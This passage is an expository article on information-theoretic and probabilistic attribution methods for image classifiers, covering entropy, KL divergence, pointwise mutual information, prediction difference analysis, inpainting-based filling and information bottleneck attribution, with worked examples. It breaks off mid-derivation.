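# Information-theoretic and probabilistic explanations of image classifiers

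## Image classifiers, attribution maps and measures of information

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "sheep", "cow" or "tennis ball". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training to fit labelled examples. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a classifier produced a particular output. Explanation methods try to supply a reason afterwards, usually as an attribution map, a picture that scores each pixel or region of the image by its importance to the classifier's output.

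Attribution maps can help developers find possible gaps in the training data. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), ResNet50, a widely used network, wrongly detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The attribution map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. The researchers suspect that the training images contained few black sheep, in which case a developer could add more.

Explanation methods differ mainly in how they define "importance". Gradient-based attribution scores pixels from derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as a pixel changes. Perturbation-based attribution alters or hides parts of the image and measures how the output changes. Information-theoretic and probabilistic methods define importance through the classifier's probabilities, for instance by how much a patch of the image shifts them. Many of these methods also hide parts of the image,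 so they overlap with perturbation-based attribution.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and slides 96 small filters across it, each 7 pixels square. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by learned weights and adds up the products, so it responds strongly wherever its pattern occurs. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. The network then sets negative responses to zero (an operation called ReLU), keeps the largest response in each small neighbourhood, and applies new filters to the resulting feature maps. Zeiler and Fergus found that filters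 in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to entire objects. The last few layers combine information from all positions to produce one number per class, the class score.

A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If S(c) is the score of class c, then

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k), with the sum running over all classes k.

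Suppose three classes have scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing each by the total of 10 gives the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Since probabilities must add up to 1, a class can become more probable only because the scores of other classes fell. Some explanation methods work on the score and others on the probability, and their maps can differ for that reason alone.

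*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted a newer design, the vision transformer, from language processing. The network cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches. It flattens each of these patches into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. An extra vector, the class token, joins the sequence without representing any patch. In every layer, self-attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors, and a small network then processes each one separately. After the last layer, a classification head turns the class token into class scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

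The difference between convolutional networks and transformers matters for explanation because a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions, whereas self-attention can combine opposite corners of the image from the first layer. A method that reads the feature maps of a convolutional network must be adapted to work on a transformer, but one that alters the image and records the output works on either.

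In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) define an attribution map for an image of height H and width W as an H by W grid of numbers, each measuring one pixel's contribution to the prediction for a chosen class. They add that the definition and range of this contribution vary between methods. A score of 0.3 on one method's map therefore cannot be compared with a score of 0.3 on another's.

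### Measures of information

Information theory starts with how surprising a single outcome is. An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an outcome with probability 0.1 has 3.32 bits. The lecture slides of Schröder (2023), in *Learning to Explain*, use the example of a forecast of rain in a desert, which is highly informative because rain there is so unexpected.

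Entropy is the average surprisal of a probability distribution, and it measures uncertainty:

H(p) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)).

For the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three terms of the entropy are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to about 1.16 bits. The entropy is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class. It is highest when the probability is spread evenly, where it equals log₂ of the number of classes, or 1.58 bits for three classes and 9.97 bits for a thousand. Some papers use natural logarithms and give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

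Schröder cautions that these probabilities are the distribution the model induces, which need not match how often the classes occur in the world. A classifier that gives 99% probability to the wrong class still has an output distribution with very low entropy.

To compare two distributions one needs the KL divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler. For a distribution p and a reference distribution q it is

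D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* treats it as the information gained in updating from a prior q to a posterior p. Its value depends on which distribution is the prior. Updating from an even spread over three classes to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives 0.43 bits, while the reverse update gives 0.47 bits.

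It is tempting to measure a patch's influence by how much it reduces entropy, since a helpful patch ought to make the classifier more certain. A two-class example shows the trouble. Suppose that without a certain patch the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and that with the patch it gives "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.9. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the change in entropy is zero, although the patch has reversed the decision. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities and ignores which class each one belongs to. The KL divergence compares them class by class:

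0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) = −0.32 + 2.85 ≈ 2.5 bits.

Entropy can also rise when someone receives informative news. Commenges (2015), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, imagines a passenger on a plane whose engine catches fire with a probability of 0.001. A fire leads to a crash half the time, and without a fire the plane never crashes. Before any news, the entropy of the outcome is about 0.006 bits. If the passenger learns of a fire, a crash and a safe landing become equally likely, and the entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Measured by the reduction in entropy, the news conveyed a negative amount of information. The KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones is about 4.5 bits, which is a much better measure of what the passenger has learned. Entropy can rise in the same way when a patch makes a classifier split its probability between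 two classes instead of strongly favoring one.

In *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, Duersch and Catanach (2019) took an image that a digit classifier identified as "0" with a probability of 0.952, and compared this output with full certainty in a label. The KL divergence was 0.07 bits for the correct label, 0, and 10.44 bits for a deliberately wrong label, 3. The difference in entropy was 0.30 bits in both cases, because full certainty has zero entropy whichever digit the label names.

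None of this makes entropy useless, because the two measures agree on average. Mutual information is the average amount that knowing one variable, X, reduces uncertainty about another, Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))].

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known, averaged over the values of X. Commenges shows that the expected fall in entropy and the expected KL divergence both equal the mutual information. In the plane example both are about 0.005 bits, because the terrifying news is so rare. The problem arises only when one splits the average into individual cases, such as the explanation of a single image. According to *Novel Brain Complexity Measures Based on Information Theory*, which draws on earlier work by DeWeese and Meister, the KL form is the only way to split mutual information among single observations that always gives positive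 values.

Pointwise mutual information goes one step finer, to one observation and one class. Yi and colleagues apply it to a patch, holding the rest of the image fixed:

pointwise mutual information = log₂[P(class given the whole image) / P(class given the image without the patch)].

A positive value counts as evidence for the class and a negative value as evidence against it. In the cat-and-dog example, the patch has +3.17 bits for "dog" and −3.17 bits for "cat". Averaging these with the new probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, as weights gives the 2.5 bits of KL divergence. Yi and colleagues call this KL divergence from the prediction without the patch to the prediction with it "information gain". Information gain yields one map for the whole output, while pointwise mutual information yields a separate map for each class.

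Duersch and Catanach also object to the KL divergence, because it measures how far a prediction has moved from a uniform starting point (3.02 bits in their digit example) whether or not the prediction is right. They propose averaging the log ratio over what one now has reason to believe is true. When a label is taken as certain, their formula reduces to the log ratio for that class, which is +3.25 bits if the label is 0 and −7.11 bits if it is 3. Their objection is sensible for training a classifier but weaker for attribution, which aims to explain what the classifier did, including its mistakes.

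Every measure that compares predictions with and without a patch requires filling the hole left by the patch, because an ordinary classifier cannot accept an image with missing pixels. A crude filling produces an out-of-distribution input, an image unlike those in the training data.

### How gradient-based methods compute their scores

One backward sweep through a neural network's layers, called backpropagation, gives the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel. Saliency maps use these derivatives directly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the absolute value of the derivative in each colour channel and assigns the pixel the largest of the three. The paper's justification is that, close to the given image, the score is approximately a weighted sum of pixel values, with the derivatives as weights. A high value marks a pixel where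 a small change would affect the score a lot. Because taking absolute values discards the sign, the map does not distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the image, and there the score may have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, though x is plainly responsible for the output of 1. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image, usually all black, and moves in a straight line to the actual image, accumulating derivatives on the way. For pixel i with value xᵢ and baseline value bᵢ, the score is

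(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from baseline to image,

where F is the output for the class. In the example the derivative is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it should be. The scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice the method takes between 20 and 300 derivative calculations. It also follows from the formula that with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, however much the classifier depends on its being black.

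Grad-CAM works on feature maps inside the network instead of on pixels. In the version that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe, the procedure takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and calculates the derivative of the class score with respect to every position in them. Averaging these derivatives over one feature map gives that map a weight. The method then adds the feature maps together using these weights and sets negative totals to zero, in order to keep only the regions that speak for the class:

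map = ReLU(Σ weight(k) × feature map(k)).

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper, and has to be enlarged to cover the image. Computing it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

### How perturbation-based methods compute their scores

Occlusion is the most direct approach. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A drop in probability means that the covered region was important. In a photograph of a Pomeranian dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the most probable class became "tennis ball".

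LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many regions of an image at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and turn random subsets of them grey. They then fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs for these altered images, with one weight per superpixel as its attribution score. The fit minimises squared error and counts altered images more heavily the closer they are to the original. It also limits how many superpixels can have a nonzero weight, to ten in the paper's image example. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes. They point out that explanations of this form cannot account for some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned images "retro", the presence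 or absence of particular superpixels cannot explain the label.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) dispenses with the linear model. Petsiuk and colleagues generate random masks on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with each cell on or off with equal probability, and enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image. They multiply the image by each mask and record the probability of the class. A pixel's score is the average probability over the masks that leave it visible:

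S(pixel) ≈ Σ f(image × mask) × mask(pixel) / (N × average mask value),

with f the probability of the class and N the number of masks. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for ResNet50, which makes the method slow. A pixel with no influence at all receives the average probability across masks rather than zero, so only the differences between pixels carry meaning.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) describes extremal perturbation, which searches for the best mask instead of using random ones. For a fixed fraction a of the image area, the method looks for the mask of that size that gives the highest class score when the pixels inside it are left intact and the rest are blurred. It repeats the search for areas from 5% to 80% and reports the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold, which in the paper's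 experiments is the score of the full image. It allows only smooth masks because an unrestricted search tends to find peculiar patterns that fool the network. In one of the paper's examples, preserving about 15% of the image produced a higher score than preserving all of it. The method can also look for the region whose removal lowers the score most.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these methods can produce maps that look reasonable, but looking reasonable is separate from being correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual names for these properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images.

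Petsiuk and colleagues argue against grading attribution maps by boxes that people have drawn around objects. Their example is a classifier that labels a picture "car" because it contains a road. A map that correctly highlights the road would get a poor grade, while a map that highlights the car would get a good one even though it hides a defect that the developer needs to know about.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because they argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also reject better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to rely on the model and would make better decisions, even though the marks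 would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Such a tool may be useful, but mistaking it for an account of the model is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive but false explanation of it.

It is less clear how to establish faithfulness for a large network, because there are no known correct explanations to compare against. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone has solved this problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. Taken literally, the 2022 advice would leave little room for comparing methods. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal seems more workable.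 They regard perfect faithfulness as unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Deletion and insertion scores

The most common measurements of this sort treat an attribution map as a ranking of pixels and test that ranking on the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two of them along with RISE.

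To compute the deletion score, one sets the pixels of an image to a constant value in steps, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the probability of the predicted class for the full image and after each step. The score is the area under the curve of this probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A lower score is better, because removing the pixels that mattered should make the probability drop sharply early on. If the probability goes 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0 as successive quarters of the image are removed, the area is about 0.23. A worse ranking of the same pixels might give 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.3, 0 and an area of about 0.58.

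The insertion score instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of importance, so a larger area is better. It uses blur because restoring pixels onto a plain background creates sharp outlines, and a classifier might label an oval region a balloon. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often make up for a small blurred region from its surroundings. The choice of filling affects the result, which is one reason later researchers have questioned both scores.

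Petsiuk and colleagues reported these averages for ResNet50 when they tested their own method against competing methods. They used the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

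## Comparing predictions with and without a patch

One way to measure how much a patch matters is to compare the classifier's output for the whole image with the output it would give if the patch were missing. Yi and colleagues divide all methods of this kind into two steps: estimating the class probabilities without the patch, then measuring how far they are from the original ones. Repeating both steps across the image gives an attribution map. Occlusion, the simplest case, paints the patch grey for the first step and uses subtraction for the second. The probabilistic methods try to improve on both steps.

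### Marginalisation

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko set out the approach in 2008, and Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted it to images. The 2008 paper gives three ways to make an input unknown. Marking it as missing works only for the few classifiers that accept missing values. Retraining the classifier without it is infeasible for a large network and thousands of pixels. The remaining way is marginalisation, which means trying out many contents for the patch and averaging the predictions, with each content weighted by how probable it is given the rest of the image:

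P(class | rest) = Σ P(v | rest) × P(class | rest, v), with the sum running over all possible contents v.

An 8 by 8 colour patch consists of 192 numbers with 256 possible values each, so nobody can compute the full sum. Instead one draws N random contents v₁, …, v_N from P(v | rest) and takes a plain average:

P(class | rest) ≈ (1/N) Σ P(class | rest, vₙ).

Zintgraf and colleagues used 10 samples and noticed no significant difference with more. Yi and colleagues used 8, because the maps looked the same as those made with 1,024.

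Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the full image. Four random fillings of one patch give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). Their average, (0.35, 0.4, 0.25), is the estimated prediction without the patch. Removing the patch therefore changes the most probable class from the first to the second.

### The out-of-distribution problem

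The hard part is modelling P(v | rest), the distribution of plausible contents. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko assumed that each input is independent of the others. For images, this means filling the patch with content from the same position in other images, so a square of carpet may end up in the middle of a sky.

Zintgraf and colleagues made the filling depend on its surroundings. They reasoned that a pixel depends mostly on its close neighbours, and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. They could therefore use one multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, for every patch. They usually took patches 14 pixels wide and drew the inner 10 by 10 pixels at random, given the two-pixel border. The window slides across the image, and a pixel's score is its average over all the windows that contain it. This version of the method, called prediction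 difference analysis, produced maps that concentrated more on the object than independent filling did. In a photograph of a saxophone, independent filling had given high scores to pixels that are easy to guess from their neighbours.

A Gaussian distribution is still a poor description of natural images. Yi and colleagues showed this with a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, which the convolutional network VGG19 recognised with a probability of 0.44. When Gaussian samples replaced part of the background, the probability fell to 0.16. When they replaced part of the bird, it fell only to 0.19. Taken at face value, the background patch carried 1.46 bits of evidence for "ptarmigan" and the bird patch 1.21 bits. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the samples not looking like anything in a real photograph, because a classifier's probabilities tend to drop on such out-of-distribution inputs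 whatever the patch had contained.

Their remedy is PatchSampler, a convolutional network they trained beforehand on the ImageNet training images. It predicts the central 8 by 8 patch of a 24 by 24 pixel area from the pixels around it, giving a probability to each of the 256 possible values for every pixel and colour channel. When PatchSampler filled in the ptarmigan's background, the classifier's output hardly changed, and the resulting map highlighted the bird. That image was hand-picked, but the sampler also improved average deletion scores, and its fillings were closer to real images on a standard measure of realism. It probably still falls short of true marginalisation, since separate distributions for each pixel ignore how the pixels inside a patch depend on one another.

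Filling a patch according to its surroundings also changes what a score means. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that, to score highly, a patch now needs to be both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. If the surroundings completely determine the patch, every sample reproduces its actual content, so the prediction stays the same and the patch scores zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Independent filling would reveal that reliance, but it would produce unrealistic images.

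*PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) describes an ongoing debate between the two kinds of filling, and notes that only the conditional kind justifies reading the average as the probability of the class given the rest of the image. This seems right, but a map made with conditional filling then describes the images as well as the classifier. A zero on such a map does not prove that the patch plays no part, which matters to a developer who wants to know everything the classifier responds to.

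### Measuring the difference

Once the prediction without the patch is available, there are several ways to compare it with the original besides subtraction. Zintgraf and colleagues follow Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko in using the difference in log-odds, or "weight of evidence":

log₂[P/(1 − P)] with the patch − log₂[P/(1 − P)] without it.

Yi and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (the log ratio of the two probabilities) and information gain. The example above gives these values:

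| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the patch | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability without the patch | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Difference in probability | +0.35 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Difference in log-odds (bits) | +2.12 | −1.42 | −1.58 |
| Pointwise mutual information (bits) | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.32 |

For class 1, the odds rise from 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54 to 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, a factor of 4.33 or 2.12 bits. The probability merely doubles, which makes 1 bit. Information gain is the average of the bottom row, weighted by the probabilities with the patch:

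0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1.32) ≈ 0.37 bits.

Averaging over the fillings first affects the result. If one calculated the log ratio for each of the four fillings and then averaged, class 1 would get 1.26 bits instead of 1, because the single filling with a probability of 0.1 would have a large effect on the average.

The measures differ most when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Subtraction gives 0.1 for both a rise from 0.01 to 0.11 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but the pointwise mutual information is 3.46 bits for the first and 0.26 bits for the second. The change in log-odds is similar to the pointwise mutual information for improbable classes but much larger for near-certain ones. If a patch raises a probability from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-odds rise by 3.3 bits, while the pointwise mutual information is only 0.01 bits. A pointwise mutual information map can therefore look faint when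 the predicted probability is close to 1 and would stay close to 1 without any single patch.

*PredDiff* argues for the log ratio. If two regions of an image are independent given the class and the rest of the image, a sensible measure should find no interaction between them, meaning that the effect of removing both should equal the sum of their separate effects. Blücher and colleagues show that log ratios meet this condition, provided that the fillings for the two regions are also independent, while differences in probability and in log-odds do not. The argument is persuasive for adding up evidence from several regions, but less so for a map that only ranks patches.

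Yi and colleagues also stress that their approach treats the classifier's outputs as probabilities, so the classifier should be calibrated. Among images to which it gives a class 70%, for example, about 70% should belong to that class. They calibrate it by multiplying all class scores by one constant before the softmax. The correction never changes which class comes first, but it changes the number of bits on the map. This qualifies their claim that their maps, unlike most others, show the actual amount of information that each feature delivers. The bits measure information according to that classifier and that sampler, with everything else in the image already known, so two patches with the same evidence can both score close to zero.

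### Evidence for and against a class

Most other attribution methods show only what supports a class, but the sign of pointwise mutual information also shows what counts against it. In one of Yi and colleagues' examples, VGG19 mistook an ox for a hartebeest, an African antelope. The maps showed that the animal's face counted in favour of "ox" and its horns against it, while the horns counted in favour of "hartebeest". Yi and colleagues trace the mistake to the training images, where every hartebeest has horns but some oxen do not. If they are right, adding pictures of horned oxen would be worth trying.

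Other maps pointed to further quirks of the training data. For the class "swing", the person on the swing was stronger evidence than the swing itself, because most training pictures of swings have somebody on them. The classifier labelled several images "Band Aid" because of the printed brand name. Yi and colleagues checked this by erasing the letters one at a time, and the label's probability fell considerably after only a couple were erased. This check is more convincing than the map alone because it changes the image without using the sampler.

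They also tested negative evidence more generally by gradually removing the regions with negative scores from ImageNet test images. The average probability of the top class went up, as it should if the signs are correct.

Negative scores are harder to interpret, because a patch can lower the probability of one class by supporting another. In a photograph of a bell cote (a small bell tower), the bell counted in favour of "bell cote" and a clock counted against it. The clock supported "analog clock", and may not have reduced the classifier's score for "bell cote".

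Zintgraf and colleagues made maps for both the class scores, before the softmax, and the probabilities. For a photograph of an elephant, the three most probable classes were all types of elephant. Their score maps looked much alike because the same features identify each type. The probability maps differed, and they indicated that the ears distinguished the types. Probability maps are therefore better for showing why the classifier chose one class over the others, and score maps for showing what it associates with a class.

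Two examples involving balloons fit this reading. Yi and colleagues found that VGG19 classified a parachute as a balloon because of its orange fabric, while the ropes were evidence against "balloon". Zintgraf and colleagues tested a smaller network of the same family on a picture of a real balloon and found that the basket mattered most. The second most probable class was "parachute", and they presume that the network had learned to distinguish the two by the basket.

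### Maps without a chosen class

A map for one class is not much help when no class is clearly the most probable. VGG19 gave one photograph probabilities of 0.08 for "bassoon", 0.07 for "stethoscope" and 0.07 for "horn". The information gain map doesn't require choosing a class, and for this photograph it highlighted the stethoscope. It takes almost no extra computation, because each run of the classifier returns the probabilities of all classes.

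Information gain does not show which class a patch favoured, so a patch that misled the classifier can score as highly as one that corrected it. In another photograph, where the leading classes were "zucchini" (0.20), "slug" (0.18) and "acorn" (0.14), the map highlighted a herb at the bottom, and Yi and colleagues infer that the classifier was trying to classify the herb. The map alone does not support this inference, because it shows only that the region changed the probabilities. The separate class maps are needed to see which classes the region made more or less likely.

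### Patch size and running time

The user chooses the patch size, which affects the result. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on the output. But the positive and negative scores were hard to interpret at that scale, and very large windows blurred the map, so they settled on 10 pixels. Yi and colleagues chose 8 pixels because the resulting maps were easy to understand. They add that the best size varies between images and suggest trying several to get a more intuitive picture. This is reasonable advice for presenting a result, but a user who follows it is selecting for plausibility, and the most intuitive map may not be the most faithful.

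The methods are also slow because they require so many predictions. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20, 30 and 70 minutes per image for three different networks. Yi and colleagues report just under thirty minutes for a pair of maps on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. If an 8-pixel patch moves one pixel at a time across an image 224 pixels wide, it has 217 × 217 = 47,089 positions, and with 8 samples at each the classifier has to run about 377,000 times. Yi and colleagues found that 2 samples gave almost identical maps in a quarter of the time, and that moving the patch in larger steps could cut the time to a couple of minutes, which is still far slower than Grad-CAM.

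### Generative infilling

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster method, FIDO, which gives every pixel a probability of staying visible and draws random masks from these probabilities. An inpainting network called CA-GAN fills in the hidden areas based on the visible ones, and the classifier processes the result. FIDO then adjusts the probabilities, searching for the smallest visible area that keeps the log-odds of the class high. The final probabilities form the map. One search covers the whole image, so it takes about a minute, but it requires access to the classifier's derivatives. On a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the map included part of the net around the fish, which apparently affected the classification.

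Yi and colleagues object that CA-GAN produces only one completion for each hole, so FIDO does not average over the possible completions. With the four fillings in the earlier example, the patch would get 0.22 bits for class 1 if the network painted the first filling and 2.81 bits if it painted the last. This may matter little in practice, since Yi and colleagues' deletion scores became only slightly worse when they used CA-GAN instead of PatchSampler.

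Inpainting also helps older methods. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) used the same network to replace the grey or blurred fillings in occlusion, LIME and a mask search. It illustrates the problem with grey filling using a freight car that the classifier recognised with a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car reduced this to 0.391, but greying out the background and leaving the car visible reduced it to 0.003. The classifier evidently responds to the grey shapes themselves, since about a fifth of the greyed-out images that LIME generated were labelled "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom), regardless of what they showed. With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. Covering a large square outside the object changed the probability by an average of 0.09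 with grey and 0.04 with inpainting.

Agarwal and Nguyen also cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and measured how often a classifier still named the right species. The classifier was right for 26.4% of the images when the gap was filled with blur, 13.3% with grey and 8.9% with inpainting. They conclude that inpainting removes the evidence more thoroughly, and the comparison with blur supports them. But random noise lowered the figure to 4.4%, and noise is a very unrealistic filling. A low figure may therefore mean that the evidence is gone or that the filling itself disrupts the classification, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

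The two groups disagree about what to search for. Chang and colleagues look for the smallest region that preserves the class. Searching instead for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class gave them more spurious spots, probably because there are so many ways to raise the score of one of the 999 other classes. Agarwal and Nguyen reply that preserving the object makes the inpainting network generate a background from the object alone, which it wasn't trained to do, and that the network fills the background with feathers and beaks. Their own removal-based search beat FIDO in their tests. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the two methods also differ in other ways, but the feathers and beaks are a real defect of that inpainting network.

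Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are much better at inpainting. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared five fillings by hiding random regions and recording how much probability the original class retained. Diffusion consistently retained the most. Pieces of other training images did badly because they didn't fit the rest of the picture, even though each piece looked natural on its own.

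The same paper compares filling patches by diffusion with leaving them out, which is possible in a vision transformer because it treats an image as a collection of patches. The classifier's outputs and internal activations were closely similar in the two cases. Leaving patches out adds no artificial content, so this is good evidence that diffusion filling comes close to real absence. The retained probability is weaker evidence, because a filling that restored the hidden content exactly would get a perfect result, and a diffusion model may well restore some of that content, such as the hidden half of a dog.

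Diffusion takes a lot of computation, and a single sample biases the prediction towards whatever the model happens to generate. Averaging several samples reduces this bias but multiplies the computation. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to test attribution maps, works around further limits. The generator cannot produce some fine-grained classes, handles scattered single pixels poorly, and often just adds another object when more than half of the image is missing.

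*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) uses the same tools to show what content in a chosen region would have led to another class. It lets the classifier guide the inpainting of that region so that the new content changes the decision. This does not measure how much the actual content contributed, because the fillings are no longer a fair sample of what the region might have contained.

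### One black box explaining another

Every improvement in filling has used a larger neural network, so a critic could object that one black box now explains another. Yi and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the opacity is acceptable because anyone can look at PatchSampler's samples and understand how they affect the scores.

Looking at the samples would expose a grey smear or a misplaced beak, but it is a less reliable guide to how the classifier will react. In 2024, Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50 with the same architecture. The version with more elaborate training, which included heavily altered images, confidently recognised pictures with large parts painted over in a constant colour, while the standard version did not. A filling that looks absurd to a person can therefore severely disrupt one classifier without affecting another, and the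 researchers conclude that human judgement of filled images is inherently flawed.

A better safeguard is to examine the classifier's outputs as well as the pictures. Filling an irrelevant piece of background should change the outputs very little, and a bad filling clearly fails that test in the ptarmigan example. The spread between samples also shows how precise a score is. In the worked example, the probability of class 1 ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 across four fillings, so the score of +1 bit is a rough estimate. *PredDiff* obtains confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the fillings, which would show a user that four are too few. However, resampling won't reveal whether the sampler fills the hole with the wrong kind of content.

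## Limiting information with noise: information bottleneck attribution

Information bottleneck attribution works inside the classifier, so it does not need a second model to fill patches of the image with plausible content. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) add random noise to one layer of a trained network. The noise is the bottleneck, since it limits how much information about the image reaches later layers. They search for the most noise they can add while the network still recognises the class. Places in the layer that tolerate less noise get higher scores.

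### Mixing signal and noise

The method needs a layer that still keeps track of position. In ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues chose the end of the third group of layers, where the feature maps have 28 by 28 positions and 512 channels. That makes 401,408 numbers, or activations. They estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation over many images, and then replace the activation R with a mixture:

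Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

Here ε is random noise from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as R, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The activation passes unchanged when λ = 1 and is replaced entirely by noise when λ = 0. Each activation has its own λ, and together these values form a mask. The network's weights do not change.

A good mask lets little information through but preserves the class. If Y stands for the class, the aim is to maximise

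I(Y;Z) − β I(R;Z),

where β sets the price of information. Nobody can calculate either term exactly for a large network, so the method uses a substitute for each. For the class it uses the cross-entropy, which for one image is −ln P(target class). Lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(Y;Z).

The second term is harder because it depends on P(Z), the distribution of the mixture over all possible images. Schulz and colleagues approximate it with a simpler distribution Q(Z), in which every activation is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and independent of the others. They acknowledge that activations aren't really independent, but they show that the error can only go in one direction. Mutual information is an average KL divergence over the values of R:

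I(R;Z) = average of D(P(Z|R)‖P(Z)).

Multiplying and dividing by Q(Z) inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

I(R;Z) = average of D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z)) − D(P(Z)‖Q(Z)).

The last term is a KL divergence and cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only make the result too large. What remains is an upper bound on the mutual information, and the method minimises

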